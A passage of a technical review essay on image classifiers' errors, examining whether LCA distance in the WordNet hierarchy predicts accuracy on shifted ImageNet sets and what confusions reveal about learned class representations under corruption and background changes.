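| 3 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
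| 4 | 17 | 21 | 0 |

Related classes have similar values of the transferable feature. Classes 1 and 3 and classes 2 and 4 are the closest pairs on the confounding feature, but the hierarchy separates them. One logistic regression was trained on the transferable feature and the noise, and another on the confounding feature and the noise. The shifted test data lacked the confounding feature.

On ordinary data, the model with the confounding feature had a lower error rate than the other model (14.2% against 32.9%) but a higher LCA distance (2.0, the maximum in this hierarchy, against 1.0). On the shifted data, its error rate rose to 75.0%, while the other model's was 32.0%.

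The simulation shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but the result follows from the setup. A model that has lost its only useful feature can only guess, and random guessing among four classes gives an error rate of 75%. If Shi and colleagues had removed the transferable feature instead, the model with the lower LCA distance would have fallen to chance. Data from real shifts are needed to determine whether they mostly remove features that unrelated classes share.

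### Seventy-five models on five shifted sets

To test the hypothesis on real models, Shi and colleagues computed the average LCA distance of the wrong answers that each of 75 models gave on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. They compared each model's average with its accuracy on ImageNet-v2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Of the 75 models, 36 learned from ImageNet's class labels. The other 39, almost all versions of CLIP, learned from images with captions.

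They fitted a straight line for each shifted set and measured the fit with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the accuracy of model $i$ on the shifted set, $\hat y_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average accuracy. $R^2$ is 1 if every model lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average.

| Shifted set | $R^2$ for ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ for LCA distance |
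|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

LCA distance predicted accuracy far better on every set except ImageNet-v2. Shi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-v2 looks so much like ImageNet that networks trained on ImageNet still benefit from confounding features there.

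ResNet-50 and CLIP RN50, a CLIP model with a similar architecture, are a good example:

| | ResNet-50 | CLIP RN50 |
|---|---|---|
| LCA distance on ImageNet | 6.54 | 6.33 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 73.3% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-v2 | 61.0% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 1.8% | 21.8% |
| ObjectNet | 31.6% | 39.8% |

CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 but more accurate on the other four sets, as its lower LCA distance would predict. Part of the gap on ImageNet-A comes from how the set was built, because it contains only photographs that ResNet-50 networks had misclassified.

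CLIP could have a lower average LCA distance than ResNet-50 while making at least as many distant errors. Per thousand images, ResNet-50 makes 267 errors and CLIP makes 421. If CLIP repeated all of ResNet-50's errors and added 154 more with an average distance of about 6.0, its average would be the reported 6.33. Many of the additional errors could be confusions between similar classes that occur because CLIP has not learned ImageNet's labelling conventions.

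Less accurate networks do not always get a lower average this way. ResNet-18 makes 35 more errors per thousand than ResNet-50, and its LCA distance is higher, at 6.64. If ResNet-18 also repeats ResNet-50's errors, its additional errors have an average distance of about 7.4. So the additional errors of the two models seem to differ in kind, and the rise in LCA distance from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 is what the hypothesis predicts.

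Shi and colleagues also measured how far the fitted lines' predictions were from the actual results. They rescaled the accuracies first, so an error of 0.05 is not necessarily five percentage points. Of five methods, LCA distance had the smallest average error on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. On ObjectNet its error was 0.048, compared with 0.178 for ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-v2 it had the largest error of the five, at 0.162.

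On ImageNet-R, average confidence did about as well as LCA distance (0.113 against 0.114). Average confidence is the mean probability that a model gives its own answers on the shifted images, so it requires those images but not their labels. LCA distance can be measured without running the model under test on the shifted images, but fitting the line that predicts accuracy requires other models' results on them.

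### Two families of models, two lines

Mixing two families of models can hide a strong correlation. Suppose three label-trained models score 70%, 76% and 82% on ordinary images and 30%, 36% and 42% on shifted ones. Suppose also that three caption-trained models score 58%, 64% and 70% on ordinary images and 38%, 44% and 50% on shifted ones. Ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly within each family, but $R^2$ across all six models is 0.

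The real data behave much like this. Shi and colleagues' appendix gives $R^2$ for each family alone:

| Shifted set | Label-trained: accuracy | Label-trained: LCA | Caption-trained: accuracy | Caption-trained: LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.824 | 0.798 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.691 |
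| ObjectNet | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.936 |

LCA distance correlates strongly with shifted accuracy within both families, so the correlation is not a result of pooling them. But pooling does create nearly all of LCA distance's advantage over in-distribution accuracy. The only sizeable advantage within a family is for caption-trained models on ImageNet-A. In-distribution accuracy is slightly better for ranking models within a family, since its rank correlation with shifted accuracy was higher in nine of the ten comparisons.

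Within each family of models, LCA distance and accuracy on ImageNet itself are strongly correlated. The $R^2$ is 0.973 among the label-trained networks and 0.938 among the caption-trained models, but only 0.174 when the two families are pooled. The strong correlation within families is compatible with the earlier finding that mistake severity has hardly changed over the years, since LCA distance can fall consistently as the error rate falls and still fall very little. For example, the LCA distances of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.1.

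Much of the pooled result therefore comes from one difference between two groups. Caption-trained models make closer mistakes on ImageNet than other models of similar accuracy, and they also do better on four of the shifted sets. Any other measurement that separated the groups in the right direction could also predict shifted accuracy well. Shi and colleagues do not include the obvious baseline, which would predict shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy plus a label for the model family.

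Training data could explain both CLIP's higher accuracy on shifted images and its closer mistakes. Web collections contain drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R may be less of a shift for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues raised the same concern about ImageNet-C. CLIP's weaker fit to ImageNet's labelling conventions could also lower its average LCA distance. Both effects could occur even if CLIP relies on backgrounds as much as a network trained on ImageNet does.

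There are also fewer than 75 independent observations. The list of caption-trained models includes OpenAI's CLIP weights for RN50 three times, and five pairs of models appear to be the same network saved one training epoch apart. Eight of the 36 label-trained networks are versions of VGG.

A third family of models, such as self-supervised networks trained on large datasets, would better test whether the LCA line holds beyond the two groups it was drawn through. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared a much larger pool of models and found that vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted images. The best of them scored 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised network trained on a large dataset, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole lead. *Beyond Accuracy* also found that several published results from small pools of models changed in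 the larger pool.

### Corruptions and newer predictors

Shi and colleagues did not test ImageNet-C, so their results leave open whether closer mistakes on clean photographs predict accuracy under noise or blur. They argue that artificial noise is a limited kind of shift and that robustness to it often doesn't carry over to natural shifts. They also expect LCA distance to distinguish models less well on datasets with few classes, such as CIFAR.

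A newer predictor does cover corruptions. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare a model's probability vectors for pairs of ordinary images:

$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{SV}{AV}$$

$SV$ is the average squared distance between the two vectors when both images show the same class, and $AV$ is the average when they show different classes. The score uses no taxonomy, and it is close to 1 if a model gives nearly the same output for all huskies but very different outputs for huskies and bottles.

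Across 27 ImageNet classifiers, STAMP had a rank correlation of at least 0.905 with accuracy on each of five shifted sets. After adjustment for ImageNet accuracy, the correlation was about 0.94 on ObjectNet and 0.66 on ImageNet-C. STAMP, measured on clean photographs, can therefore add to what ImageNet accuracy predicts even for corrupted images, although it added least there. All 27 models have ImageNet classifiers, so the result doesn't depend on mixing them with zero-shot CLIP models. Mahbub and Biswas do not list LCA distance among their baselines, so it is unclear whether it or STAMP would predict better on the same models.

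Other studies from 2026 look for predictors inside the network:

- *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) connects the features of similar images in a graph and reports that two properties of the graph predict accuracy on corruption benchmarks.
- *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) compares the internal pathways that networks use for each class, with one term for confusion between classes. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with shifted accuracy across 48 networks on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
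- Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compared an older and a newer set of published weights for each of 20 architectures. The newer weights were more accurate on ImageNet, but the older ones transferred better in models where they had the richer class geometry, measured by effective dimension and a related quantity called utility.

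Chou and colleagues tested transfer to new classes, which is a different task from recognising shifted images of known classes. Their design would still suit LCA distance well, because it compares two sets of weights for the same architecture and so avoids mixing model families.

### Hierarchies built from a network's features

If WordNet matters because it records meaning, a hierarchy built from image features should predict accuracy on shifted images less well than WordNet does. Shi and colleagues tested this by recalculating every model's LCA distance with each of the 75 hierarchies they had clustered from the models' features. The table gives the correlation coefficients $r$, the square roots of the $R^2$ values used above.

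| Shifted set | WordNet | Clustered hierarchies, average | Clustered hierarchies, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.72–0.86 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72–0.83 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65–0.78 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58–0.72 |
| ObjectNet | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.95 |

WordNet gave a higher correlation than even the best of the 75 hierarchies on all four strongly shifted sets. This doesn't support the statement on Shi and colleagues' project page that such a hierarchy performs as well as WordNet. The average correlation of 0.93 on ObjectNet is still high, so a useful hierarchy does not have to come from people.

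The gap might mean that relatedness in meaning adds something beyond visual similarity. But the clustered hierarchies are also cruder than WordNet, which alone could weaken the correlations.

### Training with the hierarchy

A correlation across existing models cannot show whether making closer mistakes would improve a model, because the models differ in data, architecture and training method all at once. Shi and colleagues therefore also changed the training. They kept each network's features fixed and retrained only the last layer with a loss that rewards probability on related classes:

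$$L = 0.03\,L_{\text{CE}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 - M_{yk}) \log p_k$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $K$ is the number of classes, $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $M_{yk}$ is the distance between the true class $y$ and class $k$, rescaled from 0 to 1. In the sum, the true class has weight 1 and the most distant class has weight 0. Finally, they averaged the new layer's weights with those of a layer trained in the ordinary way.

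| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.4 → 69.4% | 31.9 → 33.8% | 1.1 → 1.2% | 27.0 → 28.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5 → 79.8% | 36.5 → 42.5% | 10.3 → 16.2% | 43.2 → 45.5% |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 75.9% | 40.5 → 41.5% | 8.0 → 8.6% | 27.6 → 28.1% |
| ViT-L | 76.8 → 76.8% | 42.2 → 43.6% | 10.6 → 11.5% | 28.7 → 29.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.0 → 82.1% | 42.4 → 44.3% | 21.8 → 25.3% | 44.4 → 45.5% |
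| Swin | 83.1 → 83.2% | 43.5 → 45.3% | 29.5 → 32.7% | 48.3 → 49.5% |

ResNet-50 gained six points on ImageNet-R, while the other five networks gained between one and two. This ResNet-50 started from 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% in the correlation study, so it evidently had different weights. The other five networks' gains depended on averaging the layers. Without averaging, and with settings that did not lower ImageNet accuracy, their results on ImageNet-R changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 points.

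Because the features stayed the same, the improvement must come from the new last layer. This supports the claim that a preference for related classes can itself help on shifted images more strongly than the correlation does. It does not support the whole hypothesis, because a network with fixed features can give the neck more weight than the grass but cannot learn to detect necks. Shi and colleagues also report accuracy but not LCA distance after the retraining, so it is unclear how much closer the mistakes became. The gain of one or two points is small compared with the 20-point gap between ResNet-50 and CLIP RN50 on ImageNet-R.

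Some of the gain might come from softer targets of any kind. The formula appears to raise the distances to the power of 25 before rescaling them, so a class at 90% of the maximum distance would still get a weight of about 0.93, and training would mostly discourage the furthest answers. A run with a shuffled hierarchy would show how much the actual relations between classes matter, but the ablation doesn't include one. The ResNet-18 results are a partial substitute. The gain on ImageNet-R was 3.2 points with WordNet and between 0.5 and 1.8 with four clustered hierarchies, so the choice of hierarchy does seem to matter, at least on that set.

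Researchers disagree about whether hierarchical training outperforms ordinary training. In *Hierarchy in Vision Models*, a short literature review, Stevens (2024) concludes that hierarchical objectives never outperform ordinary ones and considers lower accuracy an unavoidable tradeoff for better mistakes. His review includes a possible counterexample, a 2022 method that reached 79.1% on ImageNet compared with 77.6% for cross-entropy. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) also reports consistent gains over cross-entropy, with larger gains for deeper and more irregular hierarchies.

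Shi and colleagues also tested an intervention that needed no training, using a CLIP model. They replaced class names such as "dalmatian" with descriptions that included the class's parent categories, in this case dog and animal. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 66.7% to 68.5%, whereas descriptions with randomly chosen parent categories lowered it to 55.7%. The random categories may have lowered accuracy simply because they were misleading. The correct descriptions raised accuracy by 3.7 points on ordinary ImageNet and by 1.8 to 4.0 points on the shifted sets, so they seem to have helped CLIP identify the classes in general rather than made it more robust to shift.

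## What do the errors show about learned representations?

A network that mistakes huskies for malamutes far more often than for bottles has learned something about dogs. The argument from such errors to what the network has learned has three steps:

1. The network confuses two classes, so their images must have similar feature vectors.
2. The feature vectors are similar, so the network must encode something that the classes share.
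3. The classes are related in meaning, so the shared content must be part of that meaning.

For clean photographs, the argument from errors to representations holds up fairly well until its last step, where visual similarity explains most of the evidence just as well as similarity in meaning does. For corrupted images, even the first step is doubtful, because corruption can move an image's feature vector into the region the classifier assigns to another class without bringing it close to the feature vectors of that class's images.

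### From a confusion to a feature vector

When a network labels a husky "malamute", the malamute logit must exceed the husky logit:

$$(w_{\text{mal}} - w_{\text{hus}})\cdot h + b_{\text{mal}} - b_{\text{hus}} > 0$$

This shows only which side of one boundary the feature vector $h$ lies on. The inequality depends on a single weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so the image could differ from typical malamutes in every other respect.

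The misclassified images may also be unusual, so confusion rates describe images near the edge of a class better than typical ones. If a network labels 10% of huskies "malamute", it could still represent the other 90% as a compact group far from the malamutes, with only the puppies and the badly lit dogs near the boundary.

A classifier may also appear to mistake huskies for malamutes because images are mislabeled or the two class definitions overlap. Or it may predict "malamute" for many unrelated images, including cats and trucks, in which case the error is poor evidence about how it represents huskies.

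### What close feature vectors can mean

Two classes can have similar feature vectors because the network encodes what they share, or because it fails to encode how they differ. A network with only two features, one for fur and one for wheels, would often confuse huskies with malamutes, which looks like semantic bias, but it would confuse huskies with tabby cats just as often. The errors suggest that a network encodes something specific to dogs only if it confuses huskies with malamutes more often than with cats.

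Corruption makes it harder to judge what the errors show about learned representations. Blur can bring two breeds closer together in feature space by removing the details that distinguish them. If a corruption shrinks all feature vectors towards zero, every class moves closer to every other, and the new confusions reflect lost information.

The features that similar classes share may be in the background rather than the object. When Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from photographs, the networks still mistook one class for a similar one much more often than expected by chance. A network that detected only snow could therefore mistake a husky for a malamute. Other shared features may be too faint for people to see, which may be one reason adversarial training made the wrong answers on clean images less similar to the correct ones.

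### Meaning or appearance?

Related classes usually look alike, so most errors fit both explanations. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, attribute the overlap to common functions, environments and genetic origins. For the link between the two kinds of similarity they cite a 2011 study of ImageNet by Deselaers and Ferrari. The useful pairs for telling meaning from appearance are those that match in only one of the two:

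| | Related in kind | Not related in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Look alike | Husky, malamute | Brain coral, jackfruit |
| Look different | Malamute, Mexican hairless | Husky, bottle |

Where visual and semantic similarity differ, the limited evidence suggests that errors follow visual similarity. Networks tended to mislabel web images of Egyptian cats as Mexican hairless dogs, which look similar. In adversarial tests on WordNet's "mechanisms", which are related by function rather than looks, networks mistook one mechanism for another barely more often than expected by chance. Each result is weak evidence on its own, since the first concerns a single kind of cat and the second a group of twelve classes.

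The closest thing to a controlled test is a training experiment by Bertinetto and colleagues. Their networks were much worse at keeping mistakes close to the correct class in a shuffled taxonomy than in the real one. Networks therefore can't learn every grouping equally well, and the images must offer some basis for the real one.

But shuffling removes both visual and semantic similarity. It might group huskies with teapots, which don't look like dogs and aren't otherwise related to them. Two more taxonomies would separate the explanations. One would group classes only by appearance, putting brain coral with jackfruit, and the other only by use, putting corkscrews with wine bottles. If networks learned the appearance taxonomy as easily as WordNet and the use taxonomy as badly as the shuffled one, appearance would be enough to explain the original result.

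### Similarity read from the final layer

Researchers can also measure which classes a network treats as similar without looking at its errors. Filus and colleagues did this for eight networks trained on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. Like Mopuri and colleagues, they compared the final-layer weight vectors of every pair of classes by cosine similarity, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. They then kept only the set of links with the highest total similarity that connects all the classes without forming a loop (a maximum spanning tree), which leaves 99 of the 4,950 pairs. In other versions, they first divided the classes into clusters and built a separate tree for each.

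Their measure of semantic depth, which they call Similarity Depth, is the average WordNet depth of the lowest common ancestor over the set of links $E$:

$$SD = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(a,b)\in E} \text{depth}\big(\text{LCA}(a,b)\big)$$

The lowest common ancestor of a golden retriever and another breed of dog is "dog" or a category below it, at depth 14 or more. For a golden retriever and a garbage truck, it is "whole", at depth 4.

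The networks scored between 7.08 and 7.64 with one tree for all classes, while trees built from WordNet's similarities scored about 8.5. Filus and colleagues conclude that the networks' class similarities go well beyond general categories.

An average depth score makes it hard to establish what the errors show about learned representations. Depth 7 in the class hierarchy is "animal" on the golden retriever's path and "container" on the garbage truck's, and a score of 7.5 could combine very specific links between dogs with links between unrelated classes. The score should also be compared with a random baseline, because even a retriever and a truck share an ancestor at depth 4.

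DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, scored 7.68, slightly above all eight other networks. It has no class weights, so Filus and colleagues compared its classes using averaged features, and its score is therefore not exactly comparable with the others. Still, the result suggests that a network can learn neighbourhoods much like WordNet's from images alone.

Some strongly linked classes were not closely related in WordNet. One network linked coral reefs with boletes, which are mushrooms, and with the rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs. Another linked toucans with green mambas. To interpret these links, Filus and colleagues examined the training images in each class that matched the other class's weight vector most and least closely. They suggest that the boletes grow in coral-like clumps, that the toucans and snakes share green markings and similar surroundings,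 and that photographs often show the fish and the reef together. The fish and the reef are also related in meaning, but a taxonomy counts them as distant because they are not the same kind of thing.

#### How many errors does this similarity explain?

To relate class similarity to errors, Filus and colleagues built another graph from each network's confusion matrix. They then calculated what share of its links also appear in the graph from the weights:

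$$C = \frac{|E_{\text{conf}} \cap E_{\text{weights}}|}{|E_{\text{conf}}|}$$

They report that similar weights explained a larger share of confusions in networks with greater semantic depth. However, the measure counts links, and a link can represent two misclassified images or twenty, so it does not give the share of a network's errors that similar weights explain. Two unrelated trees on 100 classes would share about 2% of their links by chance (99 of the 4,950 possible links).

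A looser version counts a confusion as explained if any path in the weight graph connects the two classes. If the graph is a single tree, every pair is connected, so the score is always 100%. This version is useful only when the classes fall into small, separate clusters.

#### Weights are not average features

A class's weight vector shows how the network separates that class from the others, and it may differ from the average features of the class's images. Suppose the average husky has features $(1, 0.1)$ and the average malamute $(1, -0.1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A final layer with weights $(0, 1)$ for husky and $(0, -1)$ for malamute separates them correctly, but the two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of −1.

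Real networks show a milder version of this gap. Bersch and colleagues averaged the distances between class weights over ten ImageNet classifiers and compared this average with two measures based on DINOv2. When they trained a new final layer on DINOv2's features, the distances between its weights had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the average. Comparing photographs directly using the same kind of features gave a correlation of 0.43. So two reasonable ways of measuring class similarity from one network can give quite different rankings.

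### How the similarities develop during training

Filus and Żarski followed six convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks through 400 epochs of training on mini-ImageNet. At each stage they compared three tables of class similarity, taken from the final-layer weights, the confusion matrix and WordNet. They measured agreement between two tables by cosine similarity, excluding the diagonals.

The weight vectors of the most similar classes moved closer together until about epoch 15 in the convolutional networks and epoch 40 in the transformers, then moved apart and eventually settled. Most of the gain in agreement with WordNet came in about the first 25 epochs, while accuracy kept improving markedly for 50 to 100 epochs. Agreement between the weights and the confusions also peaked around epoch 25.

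The early confusion matrices contained vertical stripes, meaning that a few labels received errors from many classes. Such sinks can therefore also appear on clean images when a network has had little training.

During training, the mistakes became more related to the right answer and then slightly less so. Filus and Żarski ranked all classes by their WordNet similarity to the true one and scored each wrong answer by its rank. The average score ended at about 0.75, where 1 is best and random answers should average roughly 0.5. Many of the late mistakes involved difficult pictures, such as a dog hidden in a box or a tiny ant among larger objects. The researchers suggest that the networks had already stopped making the more obvious mistakes. The average covers only wrong answers, so it can fall as easier pictures drop out of it.

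The levels of agreement between the tables mean little, because tables with no negative entries tend to have high cosine similarity. Two tables of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. The rise and fall in agreement during training is more informative, although a change in average similarity could also cause some of it.

Later in training, the final-layer weights of similar classes moved apart, yet the networks still mostly confused similar classes. A network can therefore keep confusing huskies with malamutes even as its final-layer weights for the two classes move apart.

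### Do the classes blend on corrupted images?

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, examined the feature vectors directly and concluded that noise breaks classes into fragments, rather than mixing related classes into a single cloud as one might expect.

They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and recorded the features in its last layer for 200 test images, 20 from each class. They linked images whose feature vectors were closer than some threshold and counted the connected groups. At the lowest threshold every image stands alone, and as the threshold rises the groups merge until only one is left. They describe the groups $C_k$ with two scores, where $T_j$ is the set of images of class $j$ and $N$ is the number of images:

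$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |C_k \cap T_j|, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_k |T_j \cap C_k|$$

Global purity $P$ is high when each group contains mostly one class. Per-class purity $H$ is high when most images of a class are in the same group. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over three samples of images.

| Corruption | Level | Groups | Per-class purity | Global purity | Accuracy |
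|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 95.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 58 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 75.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 128 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 68.3% |
| Motion blur | 5 | 94 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 81.8% |
| Fog | 5 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 75.8% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 89 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 80.0% |

The classes clearly lost their cohesion, but their images seem to have scattered more loosely than "shatter" implies, since that word suggests several small clusters per class. Under the strongest noise, the largest group of each class held about 7 of its 20 images. That left roughly 126 images for the other 118 groups, so nearly all of those groups must have been single images.

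This weakens the evidence against mixing, because an image on its own is pure by definition. The choice of threshold also matters, because Athreya and Rosen's method selects the one with the highest value of $0.7P + 0.3H$. Two hundred isolated images score $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.715$, while one group containing all ten classes scores $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.37$. When noise removes the class structure, the method will therefore tend to show isolated images, even if a slightly higher threshold would merge images from different classes.

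Athreya and Rosen did see some blending in a separate test with Gaussian noise. As the threshold rose, the classes merged earlier than they did on clean images, and in a two-dimensional projection cats began to overlap with dogs and automobiles with trucks. Accuracy was still 91.5%, so classes may blend this way under mild noise, before the features scatter.

The CIFAR-10-C results still count against the simplest picture of blending, in which misclassified images join another class's remaining cluster. At level 5 of Gaussian noise, the network misclassified about 63 of the 200 images, but only about 10 were in a group dominated by another class. A noisy cat that the network labels "dog" may therefore have features unlike those of most dogs in the same test.

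In a ResNet-50 from the same study, by contrast, the clusters collapsed almost completely when 10% of the pixels were turned black or white, and accuracy fell to exactly 10.0%. A network that gives every image the same label would have this accuracy on ten equally common classes, so a sink is a likely explanation. Whether features scatter or collapse seems to depend on both the network and the noise.

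Much of what happens earlier in the network is also not visible in the errors. In the clean transformer, per-class purity was 0.23 three layers from the end and 0.87 in the last layer, so the grouping by class formed very late. When Athreya and Rosen stored the ResNet-50's weights as 8-bit numbers, the grouping of its features changed but its accuracy did not.

### When the right class comes second

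Noise damages the object itself, but Bersch and colleagues kept the object intact and changed its surroundings. They pasted objects cut from ImageNet photographs onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes. They tested 35 models on about 954,000 of these composites, and all became less accurate as the background's original class became less similar to the object's class. Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 percentage points from the most to the least similar backgrounds.

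Similarity in that result is an average taken from the weights of ten classifiers. When the researchers instead sorted the same composites by WordNet distance, or by comparing photographs directly, accuracy fell and then rose again. The similarity that affects accuracy when object and background compete therefore matches neither closeness in a taxonomy nor simple visual resemblance. Bersch and colleagues think it reflects the features a classifier uses to tell classes apart.

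The next analysis used the internal features of five vision transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, 196 of them in ViT-B/16, and computes a feature vector for each. Most of the tested models also have an extra vector that collects information from the patches and goes into the final layer. Applying the final layer to each patch's vector separately gives a class prediction for each part of the image.

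Some images were misclassified even though at least 20 patches predicted the object correctly. Bersch and colleagues call these errors "found but lost". The table describes them for all five networks, and its third column is calculated from the published rates.

| Network | Accuracy on composites | Share of errors that were found but lost | True class in the top five for these errors |
|---|---|---|---|
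| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 11% | 94.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 33% | 98.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 20% | 96.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 17% | 96.9% |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 31% | 95.1% |

The definition almost guarantees the strong results in the last column, because if 20 patches predict the right class, that class will probably rank high overall. For ViT-B/16's remaining errors, the true class was in the top five only 37% of the time and had a median rank of 9, compared with a median rank of 2 for the found-but-lost errors. Across all of the model's errors, the true class was in the top five about 57% of the time, still far above the 0.4% expected if it were equally likely to have any rank below first.

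A wrong answer can be far from the true class even when the network has extracted plenty of evidence for that class. In ViT-B/16's found-but-lost errors, the predicted class was on average 0.77 from the true one on a weight-based scale of 0 to 1. One step earlier in the network, the distance was 0.52. In that last step, the patches moved further towards the object, while the vector that determines the answer moved away from it.

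Bersch and colleagues tested how much of this evidence they could recover by swapping the first- and second-ranked classes when their logits were close and the patches supporting the second class were more tightly clustered. This rule corrected 4,523 found-but-lost errors. It still corrected 4,277 of them when swaps between similar classes were ruled out, so in most cases the right answer had come second to a class that was not a near neighbour. The restricted version raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the same images used to tune it. With the same settings, the other four transformers gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points.

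Some errors look unrelated to the true class in a confusion matrix, but they occur because the image contains evidence for two different things and the classifier picks the wrong one. Blending between classes has little to do with these errors. Noise and blur do not add a second scene, so such errors may be rarer on ImageNet-C. Checking how highly the true class ranks on corrupted images would show whether it is also the second choice when the classifier predicts a distant class there.

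### A test with clean and corrupted images

The explanations make different predictions about which wrong labels a network will give to corrupted images, and ImageNet-C already has the images needed to compare them. A researcher could start with the images that a network classifies correctly when they are clean, which removes most label flaws and existing confusions. For each true class $i$ and wrong class $j$, the test needs three numbers:

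- $F_{ij}$, the average distance of clean images of class $i$ from the boundary with class $j$
- $T_{ij}$, the distance between the two classes in WordNet
- $s_j$, the share of errors that go to class $j$ under the same corruption at the same level, counted on images of other true classes

The probability that an error on class $i$ goes to class $j$ could then take the form

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{s_j^{\gamma}\, e^{-\alpha F_{ij} - \beta T_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} s_k^{\gamma}\, e^{-\alpha F_{ik} - \beta T_{ik}}}$$

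The fitted values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ show how much feature distance, taxonomy and sinks contribute. With $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the formula is essentially the shuffled baseline, in which only the overall frequency of each wrong label matters. Labels that receive no errors need a small positive share so that their probability is not zero.

For example, the earlier husky is 0.32 from the malamute boundary and 0.71 from the bottle boundary. Suppose that "bottle" receives 50 times as many errors from other classes as "malamute" does. If we leave out the taxonomy for now and set $\gamma = 1$, the odds of "malamute" against "bottle" are $e^{0.39\alpha}/50$. "Malamute" is then about 49 times as likely as "bottle" when $\alpha = 20$, but "bottle" is about seven times as likely as "malamute" when $\alpha = 5$.

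The researcher would fit the formula on half of the true classes and measure how well it predicts the errors on the other half, separately for each corruption and level. Dropping one term at a time would show how much each adds to the prediction. If mild corruption mostly pushes images over the nearest boundary, feature distance should predict errors well at level 1 and less well as the level rises. If sinks attract most of the errors under severe corruption, $s_j$ should account for most of the prediction at level 5. The fit will slightly overstate the contribution of $s_j$ in large groups, since malamutes, for example, also attract errors from other sled dogs.

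The taxonomy term would need a stricter control, because even if it improved the predictions after $F_{ij}$ was included, it might only be compensating for a noisy estimate of visual similarity. Adding a similarity measure from an independent network such as DINOv2 would help, as would a run with a shuffled taxonomy. The most convincing evidence would come from pairs of classes that look alike or are close in the taxonomy, but not both. If classifiers often labelled corrupted images of brain coral as jackfruit but rarely mistook one mechanism for another, appearance would be the better explanation for the errors.

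Showing that classes blend requires comparing the representation of each corrupted image with that of its clean original. If classes blend, corrupting an image of a husky should move its representation closer to those of corrupted malamutes, and by more than it moves towards those of cats or bottles. Even predicting the labels well would not be enough to show blending, because an image can cross the nearest decision boundary and remain far from other images.
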